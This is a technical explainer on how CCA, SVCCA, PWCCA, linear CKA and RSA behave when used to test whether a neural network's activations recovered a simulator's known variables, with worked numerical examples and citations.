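# CKA, CCA and representational similarity analysis as evidence that a network recovered known variables

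## What is compared, and what would count as recovery

A representational similarity index is a single number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how similar two tables of numbers are. Each table records how a system responds to the same list of inputs. Researchers use these indices to compare artificial neural networks with one another and with brains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and its variants SVCCA and PWCCA find combinations of columns in one table that correlate with combinations of columns in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each table, then compare those similarities across the two tables.

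Researchers also use these indices to test whether a network has recovered known variables. They build an environment from chosen variables, train a network on observations of it, and compute the similarity between the network's activations and the variables' true values. They treat a high score as evidence of recovery. How good that evidence is depends on what "recovery" means, and people use the word for several different things.

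### Two tables with matching rows

Jain and Wu (2026) use a typical set-up in *RigidBench*. Their simulator makes everyday objects fall, roll and collide, renders the result as video, and logs every object's position, orientation, velocity and contacts in each frame. The video model they study, Wan 2.2, generates a clip from the first rendered frame and a short description of the motion. To examine its activations, they give it noised encodings of the rendered video, but not the log. Each frame then has two records, the numbers that the model's units produce and the simulator's log.

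The question is whether a network's activation matrix X contains the ground-truth matrix Z. X holds the network's activations for n inputs, with one row per input and one column for each of p units (a unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes). Z holds the logged values of k designed variables for the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per variable. Row 17 of X and row 17 of Z describe the same input, but column 17 of X need not correspond to any column of Z. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a unit's representation as its list of responses over a finite set of inputs, which is one column of X.

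The network never receives Z directly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the steps in between: an observation function turns the world into input data, the network turns the data into activations, and some simple function, such as a linear one, maps the activations to the variables of interest. As one would expect, recovery can suffer when the observations leave out part of the state. When Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, removed more and more coordinates from the observations of a synthetic system, the average correlation between learned variables and their true counterparts fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

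### Why anyone asks

Good performance does not show that a network has recovered the known variables. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table can predict every next board of tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Ontic state recovery through prediction* that if everything a network must predict depends on one coordinate of the state, the network can predict perfectly while merging states that differ in all the other coordinates. They also prove that, for a compact set of states, prediction error and recovery error shrink to zero together once the targets are rich enough to tell every pair of states apart. In an actual training run, nobody knows beforehand whether the targets are that rich, so researchers have to examine the network's internal representations.

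Knowing whether a network recovered known variables is useful in robotics. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) reports that controller success correlates much more strongly with how accurately a visual representation predicts a simulator's state than with earlier measures.

AI alignment gives a more ambitious reason. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, people could hope to find their own concepts inside a machine that nobody designed to hold them. John Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system; those summaries are the concepts people use; and a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same ones. For balls bouncing in a box, the summary is the total energy,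 the number of balls and the volume, because chaos wipes out the rest. To test the third claim, the post proposes training learners on a simulated environment with known abstractions and then looking for those abstractions inside the learners. It leaves open how to look for them efficiently, and a similarity index seems to offer a ready-made method.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two learners that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and whose internal variables each account for all the dependence between the parts. The first learner can guarantee that its variable is a function of the second's exactly when each part alone is enough to determine the first's variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets these conditions, since any chunk of the gas reveals it and the chunks are independent given the temperature. The function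 can be nonlinear, but CCA and the usual form of CKA respond to linear relations, so either index could be low even when the guarantee holds.

Much of the empirical case for convergence comes from comparing networks with each other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, says that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater depth or width can inflate similarity scores. After correction for this, the apparent global convergence largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours survived. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trends that largely disappeared included those in CKA and SVCCA. Two networks can also agree because they share a mistake,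 a problem that a designed environment avoids by comparing a network with Z, which is correct by construction.

### A worked case

Suppose an environment has 10 variables, which the designer draws independently and standardises. We sample 2,000 states and record a layer of 512 units. The variable matrix Z is then 2,000 by 10, and the activation matrix X is 2,000 by 512. Four ideas from elementary statistics are enough to work with these matrices.

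The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Standardising a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by the square root of its variance, which gives every column of Z mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between two columns is the average product of their standardised values. It is 1 when the columns rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Two independent columns of 2,000 values typically have a correlation of about 0.02 or −0.02 by chance.

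Linear regression predicts one column as a weighted sum of others, using the weights that minimize the squared error. R² is the share of the column's variance that the prediction captures. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. With 512 columns to draw on, a regression will fit about a quarter of the variance of pure noise on the 2,000 rows that set its weights. The linear decoding R² is therefore computed on inputs held out of the fit.

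Each row of X is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and principal components describe the shape of the cloud these points form. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud spreads most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A layer can have many units but few directions that matter. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues projected a 512-unit layer of an image classifier onto 25 directions chosen by SVCCA, and the classifier kept nearly all its accuracy. The variables in Z are independent and standardised, so their cloud spreads equally in every direction and its principal components are arbitrary.

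### Recovered up to what?

Any sensible definition of recovery allows X to differ from Z. For example, unit 40 may hold minus twice the third variable. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the map from the true variables, through the observation and the encoder, to the learned codes must belong to a class of transformations stated in advance. The variables are therefore always recovered up to a transformation in that class. Let a be the position of a cup on a table and b the position of a knife beside it.

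| Class of transformation | Two learned codes | How to undo it | Linear R² for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | −2b, 3a | swap, then divide | 1 |
| Invertible linear mixing | a + b, a − b | take half the sum and half the difference | 1 |
| Separate nonlinear distortion | a³, b³ | take cube roots | 0.6 |

The value of 0.6 assumes that a and b follow the standard normal distribution. Although the cubes preserve all the information, since every number has exactly one real cube root, a linear regression misses two fifths of the variance. The two values of 1 illustrate Joshi and colleagues' point that linear R² cannot distinguish one-to-one recovery from a thorough mixture of the variables.

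Some training methods can guarantee only that a network recovers mixtures of the true variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is so for joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the encoding of a related observation, such as the next frame, without reconstructing its pixels. If the true variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their joint distribution has the same shape after any rotation. A training objective that depends only on the distribution of the codes therefore gives the same score to a and b as to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

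The textbook definition also assumes as many codes as variables, but the worked case has 512 units for 10 variables. Joshi and colleagues handle the mismatch by letting some subset of the codes represent the variables and ignoring the rest. For linear mixing, a looser definition suits wide layers. It requires a 512-by-10 matrix of weights B such that XB equals Z once the columns of X have mean zero, which is equivalent to a linear decoding R² of 1 for all ten variables. The activations can also contain information in a form that fits none of the three classes. In one of Joshi and colleagues' constructions, a voltage equals the square root of the sum of two squared codes, and neither code alone predicts it.

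### Present, separable, used

"The network recovered the variables" can mean that the activations contain information about the variables, that each variable is represented separately in the activations, or that the network uses the information to produce its output. These claims need different evidence.

Presence is the easiest to show. If a regression on the network's activations predicts the cup's position on held-out inputs, the activations contain that position. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) follows a common convention by fitting a linear probe to test whether a variable is directly accessible and a small nonlinear one to test whether the network has retained it in any form. A variable can also be present without the network having learned it. Jain and Wu could read position and contact linearly from Wan's activations (velocity and orientation only weakly), but a copy of the same network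 with random weights also scored above chance, because its input already had spatial structure. Li and colleagues accordingly count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input data.

Separability is a stronger requirement than presence, and networks that do very well on presence often fail it. On a simulated control task called OGB, Liu and colleagues found that a nonlinear decoder predicted the state from one model's codes with an R² of 0.989. Under the best possible pairing of each code with one true variable, the average correlation was 0.485. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) shows a similar gap on a benchmark of falling objects, where two methods retained the joint state almost perfectly but no method's one-to-one score exceeded 0.714.

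The gap matters when Z is unavailable, because fitting a regression to unmix the codes requires Z. Zheng and colleagues imagine a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If one code mixes the two positions, changing that code to move the cup also moves the knife.

A layer can hold the variables without the network using them. Li and colleagues describe a layer with two parts, where one part holds the variables and later layers take input only from the other. Every decoder would succeed on such a layer, but the variables would have no effect on the output. Testing whether the network uses the variables requires an intervention. When Jain and Wu removed the directions aligned with object position from Wan's activations, the model's error rose far more than when they removed the same number of random directions or the same amount of variance along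 principal components. No index computed from X and Z can replace that experiment, because neither table records what the later layers do.

### Indices built for a different comparison

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. They wanted to know whether networks with different random starting weights learn similar representations, whether layers of different architectures correspond, and how much the training dataset matters. They drew on neuroscience, where researchers had used RSA to compare brain areas, individuals and species, and to compare brains with networks. Researchers had also used CCA to compare modelled with measured brain activity before Raghu and colleagues applied it to network layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and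 colleagues (2023), still defines a representational measure as a function of two networks' activations on the same inputs.

Using Z as one side of the comparison is nonetheless an established practice. *SPIRE* (2025) presents a method for separating shared from private signals in recordings of several brain regions. It reports the mean canonical correlation between learned and true variables as "recovery", and the values for the shared variables of one synthetic dataset range from 0.26 to 0.91 across methods. Its main evaluation uses a cross-validated nonlinear R², which is the safer choice.

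A symmetric score suits a comparison between two networks because neither is the reference. Recovery is asymmetric, since X has to determine Z but may also contain other information. A layer that encodes the lighting and the grain of the table along with all ten variables has still recovered those variables. Such extra information is normal when k is 10 and p is 512, but an index that compares all of X with all of Z can give the layer a lower score because of it.

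The columns of Z also have units that somebody chose. Recording the cup's position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by ten thousand, with no change in the world or the network. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the scale of directions in a trained network is informative because it is consistent across training runs, but that argument doesn't apply to units chosen by the designer. Standardising the columns removes the effect of units, but it is also a choice to count all ten variables equally. Klabunde and colleagues remark that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes already have fixed meanings, as in word embeddings with an axis from "bright" to "dark". The columns of Z have fixed meanings too, yet most of the indices ignore rotations of Z.

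Finally, Z has no noise. Measurement error causes some of the disagreement between two brain recordings, so nobody expects a perfect score. A simulator's log is exact, so the linear decoding R² has a known ceiling of 1 whenever the observations reveal the full state. The researcher still has to choose which variables to list. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit whose four factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely, and a network that kept just temperature and current would have lost no information. The ten variables of the worked case all vary independently, which makes it an easier test than most real environments.

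## The CCA family: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

A designed variable seldom has its own dedicated unit, so matching the columns of X and Z one by one would miss much of the information in a layer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead compares weighted sums of columns. SVCCA and PWCCA are later modifications of CCA, and both change what the score means when one side of the comparison is Z.

### Canonical correlation, step by step

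Start by subtracting from every column its mean. Then choose 512 weights w for the units and 10 weights v for the variables. The weighted sums Xw and Zv are single columns of 2,000 numbers, and they have an ordinary correlation. CCA picks the weights that make this correlation as large as possible, and the result is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The second comes from the same search with one restriction: each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own matrix. The search ends when the narrower matrix has no directions left, which here happens after ten rounds. In symbols, round i finds

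ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Zvᵢ), with Xwᵢ uncorrelated with Xwⱼ and Zvᵢ uncorrelated with Zvⱼ for every earlier round j.

The columns Xwᵢ and Zvᵢ are called canonical variables.

This can be worked through by hand for a layer of two units. Let a and b be independent standardised variables. Unit 1 equals a + b, and unit 2 equals a − b plus enough noise to reduce its correlation with a − b to 0.6. Neither unit's correlation with a or b exceeds 0.71, but the first round of CCA pairs unit 1 with a + b, which match perfectly, so ρ₁ = 1. The second round can use only combinations uncorrelated with those from the first. That leaves unit 2 and a − b, so ρ₂ = 0.6.

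The canonical correlations also have a geometric meaning, which Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace back to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936. Each column is a vector in a space with one dimension per input. The weighted sums of X's columns form one subspace, those of Z's columns form another, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two. This gives a way to compute them without a search. If Q_X and Q_Z have perpendicular columns of length one that span the same subspaces as the columns of X and Z, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Z, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches space along its main directions.

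With a single designed variable, CCA reduces to linear regression, and ρ₁ is the square root of the R² on the rows used for the fit. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code released with the early papers on the method, describes a comparison of this kind. It matches each layer of an image classifier with a ground-truth vector for one class, and reports that "fire truck" emerges at earlier layers than "husky". (In the 2017 paper the target was the network's own output for the class, which is not ground truth.)

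### Two averages

Ten correlations are not yet an index. Let m be the smaller of p and k. The two usual summaries are

mean correlation: ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ) / m

mean squared correlation: R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₘ²) / m

The two-unit layer scores 0.8 on the first summary and 0.68 on the second. Both are called "CCA similarity", so a reported value should be given with its formula. Statistical packages often print the sum of the squares as Pillai's trace, and dividing that by m gives the second summary.

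The mean squared correlation, R²_CCA, is easier to interpret. Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals the R² from a regression that uses the wider matrix to predict the narrower one after the narrower one's columns have been made perpendicular. The ten variables in the worked case are independent and standardised, so they are almost perpendicular already. R²_CCA is therefore very nearly the average R² from linear regressions that predict each variable from the activations, measured on the same rows used to fit them. Regression on the two-unit layer confirms this, fitting a and b with an R² of 0.68 each.

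When the designed variables are correlated, the two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose an environment logs the positions of a cup and its saucer, which have a correlation of 0.99, and a layer holds their sum exactly but nothing about their difference. Regression then fits each position with an R² of 0.995, while the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and both averages are 0.5. CCA gives the small difference between the positions the same weight as their sum. Whether that weighting is appropriate depends on what the researcher means by recovering both variables.

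Dividing by m is also misleading when the layer is the narrower matrix. If a bottleneck of four units holds four independent mixtures of the ten variables, all four canonical correlations are 1 and so is the score, even though the layer is missing at least six dimensions of Z. For a recovery claim, the divisor should be k, whatever the width of the layer.

### Why linear mixing leaves CCA unchanged

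Multiplying X by any invertible 512-by-512 matrix A leaves every ρᵢ unchanged. Any weighted sum Xw of the original columns equals (XA)(A⁻¹w), a weighted sum of the new columns, so exactly the same sums are available and the maximum in each round is the same. The same is true for Z, so recording the cup's position in centimetres has no effect on CCA. Adding a constant to a column has no effect either, because the first step removes the means.

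The three classes of transformation in the earlier table illustrate this. The code (−2b, 3a) scores 1, and so does (a + b, a − b). For (a³, b³), both canonical correlations are about 0.77, so the mean squared correlation is 0.6, the same as the linear R² in the table.

Klabunde and colleagues state that a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the researcher regards two representations as equivalent. CCA meets this requirement if the claim is recovery up to invertible linear mixing. Raghu and colleagues support this choice of invariance by noting that a layer's activations usually pass through a weight matrix W next. If an invertible matrix A mixes the activations, replacing W with A⁻¹W undoes the mixing and leaves the output unchanged.

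CCA is also less affected than most indices by the extra content of a wide layer. Gröger and colleagues describe two representations as similar under CCA when they span the same subspace. X and Z cannot do so when X has 512 units and Z has 10 variables, but the score is still 1 if Z's ten-dimensional subspace lies inside X's larger one, so whatever else the layer encodes does not lower the score.

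Kornblith and colleagues argue against CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations because neural network training is not invariant to them. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions where the inputs vary most. They also regard the scale of directions as informative, and CCA discards it by giving large principal components no more weight than small ones. In a comparison with Z, a variable encoded at a thousandth of the amplitude of the others therefore counts in full. That is defensible if the claim is only that the information is present, not that it is separable or used.

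### Layers as wide as the sample

Kornblith and colleagues proved a more damaging consequence of this invariance in 2019. Let X and Y be the activations of two different networks on the same n inputs, both p units wide, with p at least n. Assume both have rank n, so no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. Let s be any index that stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

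1. The rows of X are n independent vectors in a space of p dimensions. Add p − n further independent rows, all perpendicular to the originals. The enlarged matrix X′ is square and invertible.
2. Enlarge Y to Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Both factors are invertible, so A is too.
4. By construction X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation read XA = Y.
5. The invariance gives s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z), and XA is Y, so s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

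The score therefore cannot depend on what the network learned. For CCA the common value is 1. If the first ten columns of a full-rank matrix Y are Z, then Y scores 1 against Z, so by the theorem every other full-rank matrix of that width does too. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024) give a short proof in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*. When X has full row rank, the equation Xw = t has a solution for every target column t, so some set of weights reproduces any variable exactly. Subtracting the means confines the columns to n − 1 dimensions, so the problem already begins at p = n − 1.

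In the worked case, this happens when the sample is cut from 2,000 states to 500. The 512 units then generically fit the ten true variables perfectly, but they fit the same variables with shuffled rows, or ten columns of random numbers, just as well. Convolutional networks, which compute a grid of values for each filter, have the same problem with far larger samples. Raghu and colleagues suggest treating every grid position of every filter as a separate unit when comparing different layers. A modest 16-by-16 grid with 64 filters then has 16,384 units, so 10,000 inputs would be too few to rule out a perfect fit to random numbers.

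The score climbs gradually towards 1 as the sample shrinks towards the width of the layer. According to *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023), two subspaces must intersect when their dimensions add up to more than those of the space containing them, and each shared dimension contributes a canonical correlation of exactly 1. With 516 inputs in the worked case, the centred columns lie in a 515-dimensional space. Since 512 + 10 − 515 = 7, seven of the ten correlations equal 1 whatever the network has learned. Even with 2,000 inputs, unrelated variables would produce a mean correlation of about 0.5.

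The theorem covers every index with the invariance, so averaging the ρᵢ differently cannot help. The remedies are to use more inputs or to give up the invariance. One way to give it up is ridge CCA, which penalises large weights. Kornblith and colleagues considered it but decided against it for exploratory work, because the strength of the penalty is another number to choose and the meaning of "similarity" depends on it. As the penalty on both matrices grows, a normalised version of the score approaches linear CKA. The other way is to discard some directions before running CCA.

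### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues discarded directions because they regarded the small ones as noise. Their method has two steps:

1. For each matrix separately, find the principal components and keep the largest ones until they explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on what remains and average the correlations.

The SVCCA paper uses an example to explain why it removes low-variance directions before applying CCA. Representation A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful for something else in C. CCA returns the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although B is really a 50-dimensional representation and C is not. Removing low-variance directions first separates the two cases, provided the noise is small. This distinction is useful for comparing networks, but when testing whether a network recovered A, the identical scores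 are correct because B and C both contain A.

A problem arises when an important variable has little variance. Suppose that only ten of the layer's 512 units are active. The first three each carry one designed variable and 33% of the layer's variance, and the other seven share the remaining 1%. In the first network, those seven units carry the other seven variables exactly. In the second network, they carry only noise, so those seven variables are missing from the layer.

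With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps three directions in each network. It keeps all ten directions of Z, because the ten variables have equal variance and nine directions would explain only 90% of the total. CCA between the three-column and ten-column matrices gives three correlations, all equal to 1. Both networks therefore get a perfect average of 1.0, even though the second has lost seven of the ten variables. The first network kept those seven, but they don't contribute to its score.

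Changing the divisor doesn't fix this. The formula in the 2017 paper divides by the size of the smaller layer, which later descriptions of SVCCA take to be its size after truncation. Dividing by k = 10 instead would lower both scores to 0.3, which is correct only for the second network.

The result also depends on what "99%" refers to. The main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper defines the threshold as a share of variance, but the appendix applies it to the sum of the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. In the example, each strong direction has about 15 times the standard deviation of a faint one. The top three directions make up only 87% of the sum and the top nine 98%, so this rule keeps all ten. The first network still scores 1.0, but the second drops to about 0.3. Two researchers could therefore both report "SVCCA at 99%" on the same activations and reach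 opposite conclusions.

Truncating Z is never a good idea. If ten variables each have a variance of 1 and one is converted from metres to centimetres, that variable then accounts for 99.9% of the total variance. SVCCA then discards the other nine before the comparison begins.

Changing the threshold replaces one error with another. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) studied this with simulated data for which keeping five components was best. On average over 1,000 runs, keeping more made the estimated correlations too large, and keeping fewer made them too small. When the shared components are weaker than some unrelated ones, truncation can't keep the shared components without keeping those unrelated ones too. This would happen with an activation matrix dominated by lighting or texture.

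The truncation also makes SVCCA sensitive to linear mixing because, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes, a linear map can change which subspace survives. For example, multiplying the seven faint units by 15 makes all ten directions pass the threshold. SVCCA is still invariant to rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number, since neither changes the ranking of the components. Without the general invariance, the theorem no longer applies directly, but a very wide layer can still have the same problem. If 500 inputs produce activations that vary about equally in all 499 available directions, the threshold keeps 495 of those directions, and at least six of the ten correlations are 1 by geometry alone.

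### PWCCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept the idea that small directions matter less but replaced the cut-off with weights. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled, which suggested that those directions were noise, yet a plain average gives them the same weight as the rest.

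Their projection-weighted CCA gives each canonical correlation a weight according to how much of one chosen matrix its canonical variable accounts for. Let hᵢ be the canonical variable from that matrix, scaled to length one, and let xⱼ be the matrix's columns. Then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

where ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ multiplies the two columns entry by entry and adds up the products. To test the formula, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 units and 2,000 inputs. The pairs shared between 20 and 199 dimensions of signal, rotated in the second layer, and the remaining dimensions were separate low-amplitude noise. As the signal took up fewer dimensions, the plain mean fell steeply and PWCCA stayed fairly steady, with SVCCA in between. They designed the noise to be weak because they thought that typical of trained networks, so the test favours a method that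 trusts variance.

The formula takes its weights from only one matrix, so swapping the matrices changes the score. When one of them is Z, the choice determines what the score measures. In the network that lost seven variables, the canonical correlations are three 1s and seven 0s. The score is about 0.87 with weights from X, which emphasise the three strong units, and 0.3 with weights from Z, which count the ten standardised variables equally. The next table gives the results for both networks, ignoring chance correlations.

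| Index | Seven variables faint | Seven variables lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| PWCCA, weights from Z | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The two PWCCA values for the second network depend on the assumption that each canonical variable lines up with one unit or one designed variable. Three of the correlations tie at 1 and seven tie at 0, so CCA could just as well return rotated versions of the tied variables, which would change the PWCCA values somewhat.

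That dependence on rotation is a defect caused by the absolute values in the formula. If three units of equal variance are aligned with canonical variables whose correlations are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are equal and PWCCA is 0.60. Replacing the first two units with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, is a rotation by 45 degrees (with a reflection) and preserves every distance between inputs. Yet the first two weights grow from 1 to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, the third stays at 1, and the score rises to 0.64. PWCCA is therefore not invariant to rotation or linear mixing of the matrix that supplies the weights. It is invariant to multiplying the whole matrix by one number and to adding constants. Reordering the units cannot change the score either, because the formula sums over them, although Klabunde and colleagues list reordering among the changes that affect it.

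Mixing the columns of the *other* matrix has no effect, since only the subspace it spans matters. Taking the weights from Z therefore keeps the score invariant to linear mixing of the network's activations, as a claim of recovery up to linear mixing requires. However, the score again depends on Z's units of measurement. One variable in centimetres among nine standardised ones would get about 92% of the weight.

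Squaring removes the rotation problem. Kornblith and colleagues show that if the formula uses ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩² and ρᵢ² and takes its weights from the narrower matrix, the result equals the R² of a linear regression that predicts that matrix from the other one. In the worked case Z is the narrower matrix, so the modified PWCCA is the share of the designed variables' variance that the activations predict on the rows used for the fit. Running the regression directly is simpler, and it can also be scored on held-out inputs.

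Researchers do not always report which matrix supplied the weights. Kornblith and colleagues added the scores from both directions in their experiments. The RDocumentation page for *pwcca*, a function in the R package repsim, describes its output as a symmetric matrix, although the 2018 definition is asymmetric. Weighting also does not protect against wide layers, because when every ρᵢ is 1, any weighted average of them is also 1.

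### What high and low scores license

If there are many more inputs than units and the plain CCA score is well above chance, a mean correlation of 1 means that every designed variable is a linear function of the activations on these inputs. A mean of 0.9 over ten correlations is ambiguous. One direction of Z could be missing entirely while the other nine are recovered perfectly, or all ten could be present with an R² of 0.81. Distinguishing these cases requires the separate correlations. Low scores are more trustworthy than high ones in one respect, because CCA finds the best linear readouts on the same inputs used to compute the score, and overfitting pushes the score up. A low mean over all ten variables therefore shows that at least some linear combination of them cannot be read out linearly with much accuracy, though the layer might still encode it nonlinearly.

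We can't interpret an SVCCA score without knowing how many directions the truncation kept from each matrix. If it kept all of Z and at least ten directions of X, a score of 1 supports a stronger conclusion than the same CCA score would, because it shows that all ten variables can be read from the layer's dominant directions. If it kept fewer than ten directions of X, a score of 1 shows only that those directions are linear functions of the designed variables. A low score means that the retained directions align poorly with Z, but the discarded directions may still fully encode the variables.

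If the weights come from Z and the variables are standardised, PWCCA supports roughly the same conclusions as plain CCA. If the weights come from X, a high score shows that the canonical variables with the most influence on the activations match something in Z, but the network may still have lost most of the variables in Z. A low score means that the heavily weighted canonical variables match Z badly, though a few with little weight may match it perfectly.

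## CKA and RSA: comparing similarities between inputs

CCA searches for weighted sums of units that match weighted sums of variables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) need no search because they compare pairs of inputs instead of columns. For example, two scenes with nearly the same cup and knife positions should have nearly the same activations. The review *Representational geometry* points out that this approach is practical because nobody has to match individual units across the two systems. X may have 512 columns and Z only ten, but both produce a table with one row and one column per input.

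### Linear CKA from its parts

As with CCA, we first subtract each column's mean. The similarity of inputs i and j is then the dot product of their rows in X, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The matrix XXᵀ contains this similarity for every pair of inputs. In the worked case, XXᵀ and ZZᵀ each have 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns. An entry is positive when two inputs differ from the average input in similar ways and negative when they differ in opposite ways.

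To compare the two similarity matrices, multiply each entry of XXᵀ by the matching entry of ZZᵀ and add up the products. This total, ⟨XXᵀ, ZZᵀ⟩, also grows with the overall scale of the activations, so linear CKA divides it by the size of each matrix:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, ZZᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖ZZᵀ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially a measure of the angle between the two matrices. CKA is the cosine of that angle when each matrix is treated as one long list of numbers. Code for CKA usually divides the numerator by (n − 1)² and labels the result HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion).

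An identity that Kornblith and colleagues use makes the numerator easier to interpret. Write xᵤ for the column of unit u and zᵥ for the column of variable v. Then

⟨XXᵀ, ZZᵀ⟩ = Σᵤ Σᵥ (xᵤ · zᵥ)²

The proof changes the order of summation. The entry of XXᵀ for inputs i and j is the sum of xᵢᵤxⱼᵤ over all units u, and the entry of ZZᵀ is the sum of zᵢᵥzⱼᵥ over all variables v. Multiplying the two entries and summing over all i and j gives one term for each pair of unit and variable, (Σᵢ xᵢᵤzᵢᵥ)(Σⱼ xⱼᵤzⱼᵥ). Both factors equal the dot product xᵤ · zᵥ.

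Because the columns have mean zero, each of these dot products is n − 1 times a covariance, which is the correlation of the two columns multiplied by their standard deviations. The numerator of CKA therefore adds up the squared covariances of all 5,120 pairs of one unit and one variable. It can't be negative, and computing it doesn't require building a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix. However, if a follows the standard normal distribution, a unit that computes a² has zero covariance with a, so that pair adds nothing to the numerator even though the unit's value shows how far the cup is from the centre.

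### Four inputs by hand

Suppose a cup and a knife can each be in one of two positions, coded 1 and −1, and a network is shown all four combinations. If a is the cup's position and b is the knife's, unit 1's activation is 2a and unit 2's is b.

| Input | a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

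All columns already have mean zero. The first row of ZZᵀ is (2, 0, 0, −2), and the first row of XXᵀ is (5, 3, −3, −5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 10 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 20. The other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order and also give 20 each, so the numerator is 80. The squared entries add up to 272 for XXᵀ and 32 for ZZᵀ. The score is

CKA = 80 / (√272 × √32) ≈ 0.86

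The identity gives the same numerator faster. Unit 1 has a dot product of 8 with a and 0 with b, and unit 2 has a dot product of 0 with a and 4 with b. The sum of their squares is 8² + 4² = 80.

This layer represents both variables without error, each in its own unit, and a linear decoder recovers them with an R² of 1. CKA is below 1 only because unit 1 has twice the amplitude of unit 2.

For independent, standard normal a and b and a large sample, the three codes in the earlier table of transformations have these linear CKA scores with (a, b): 0.93 for (−2b, 3a), 1 for (a + b, a − b) and 0.6 for (a³, b³). The mixture scores higher than (−2b, 3a), which keeps one variable per unit, because a + b and a − b have equal variance, while −2b and 3a do not.

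### CCA weighted by eigenvalues

Kornblith and colleagues make the role of variance explicit by writing CCA and CKA in terms of principal components. Let pᵢ be the column of scores that the inputs have on principal component i of X, scaled to length one. Let λᵢ be the matching eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is n − 1 times the variance along that component. Let qⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Z, and let m be the number of columns in the narrower matrix. Then

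mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩² / m

linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between components, but CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components, while CCA counts them all equally.

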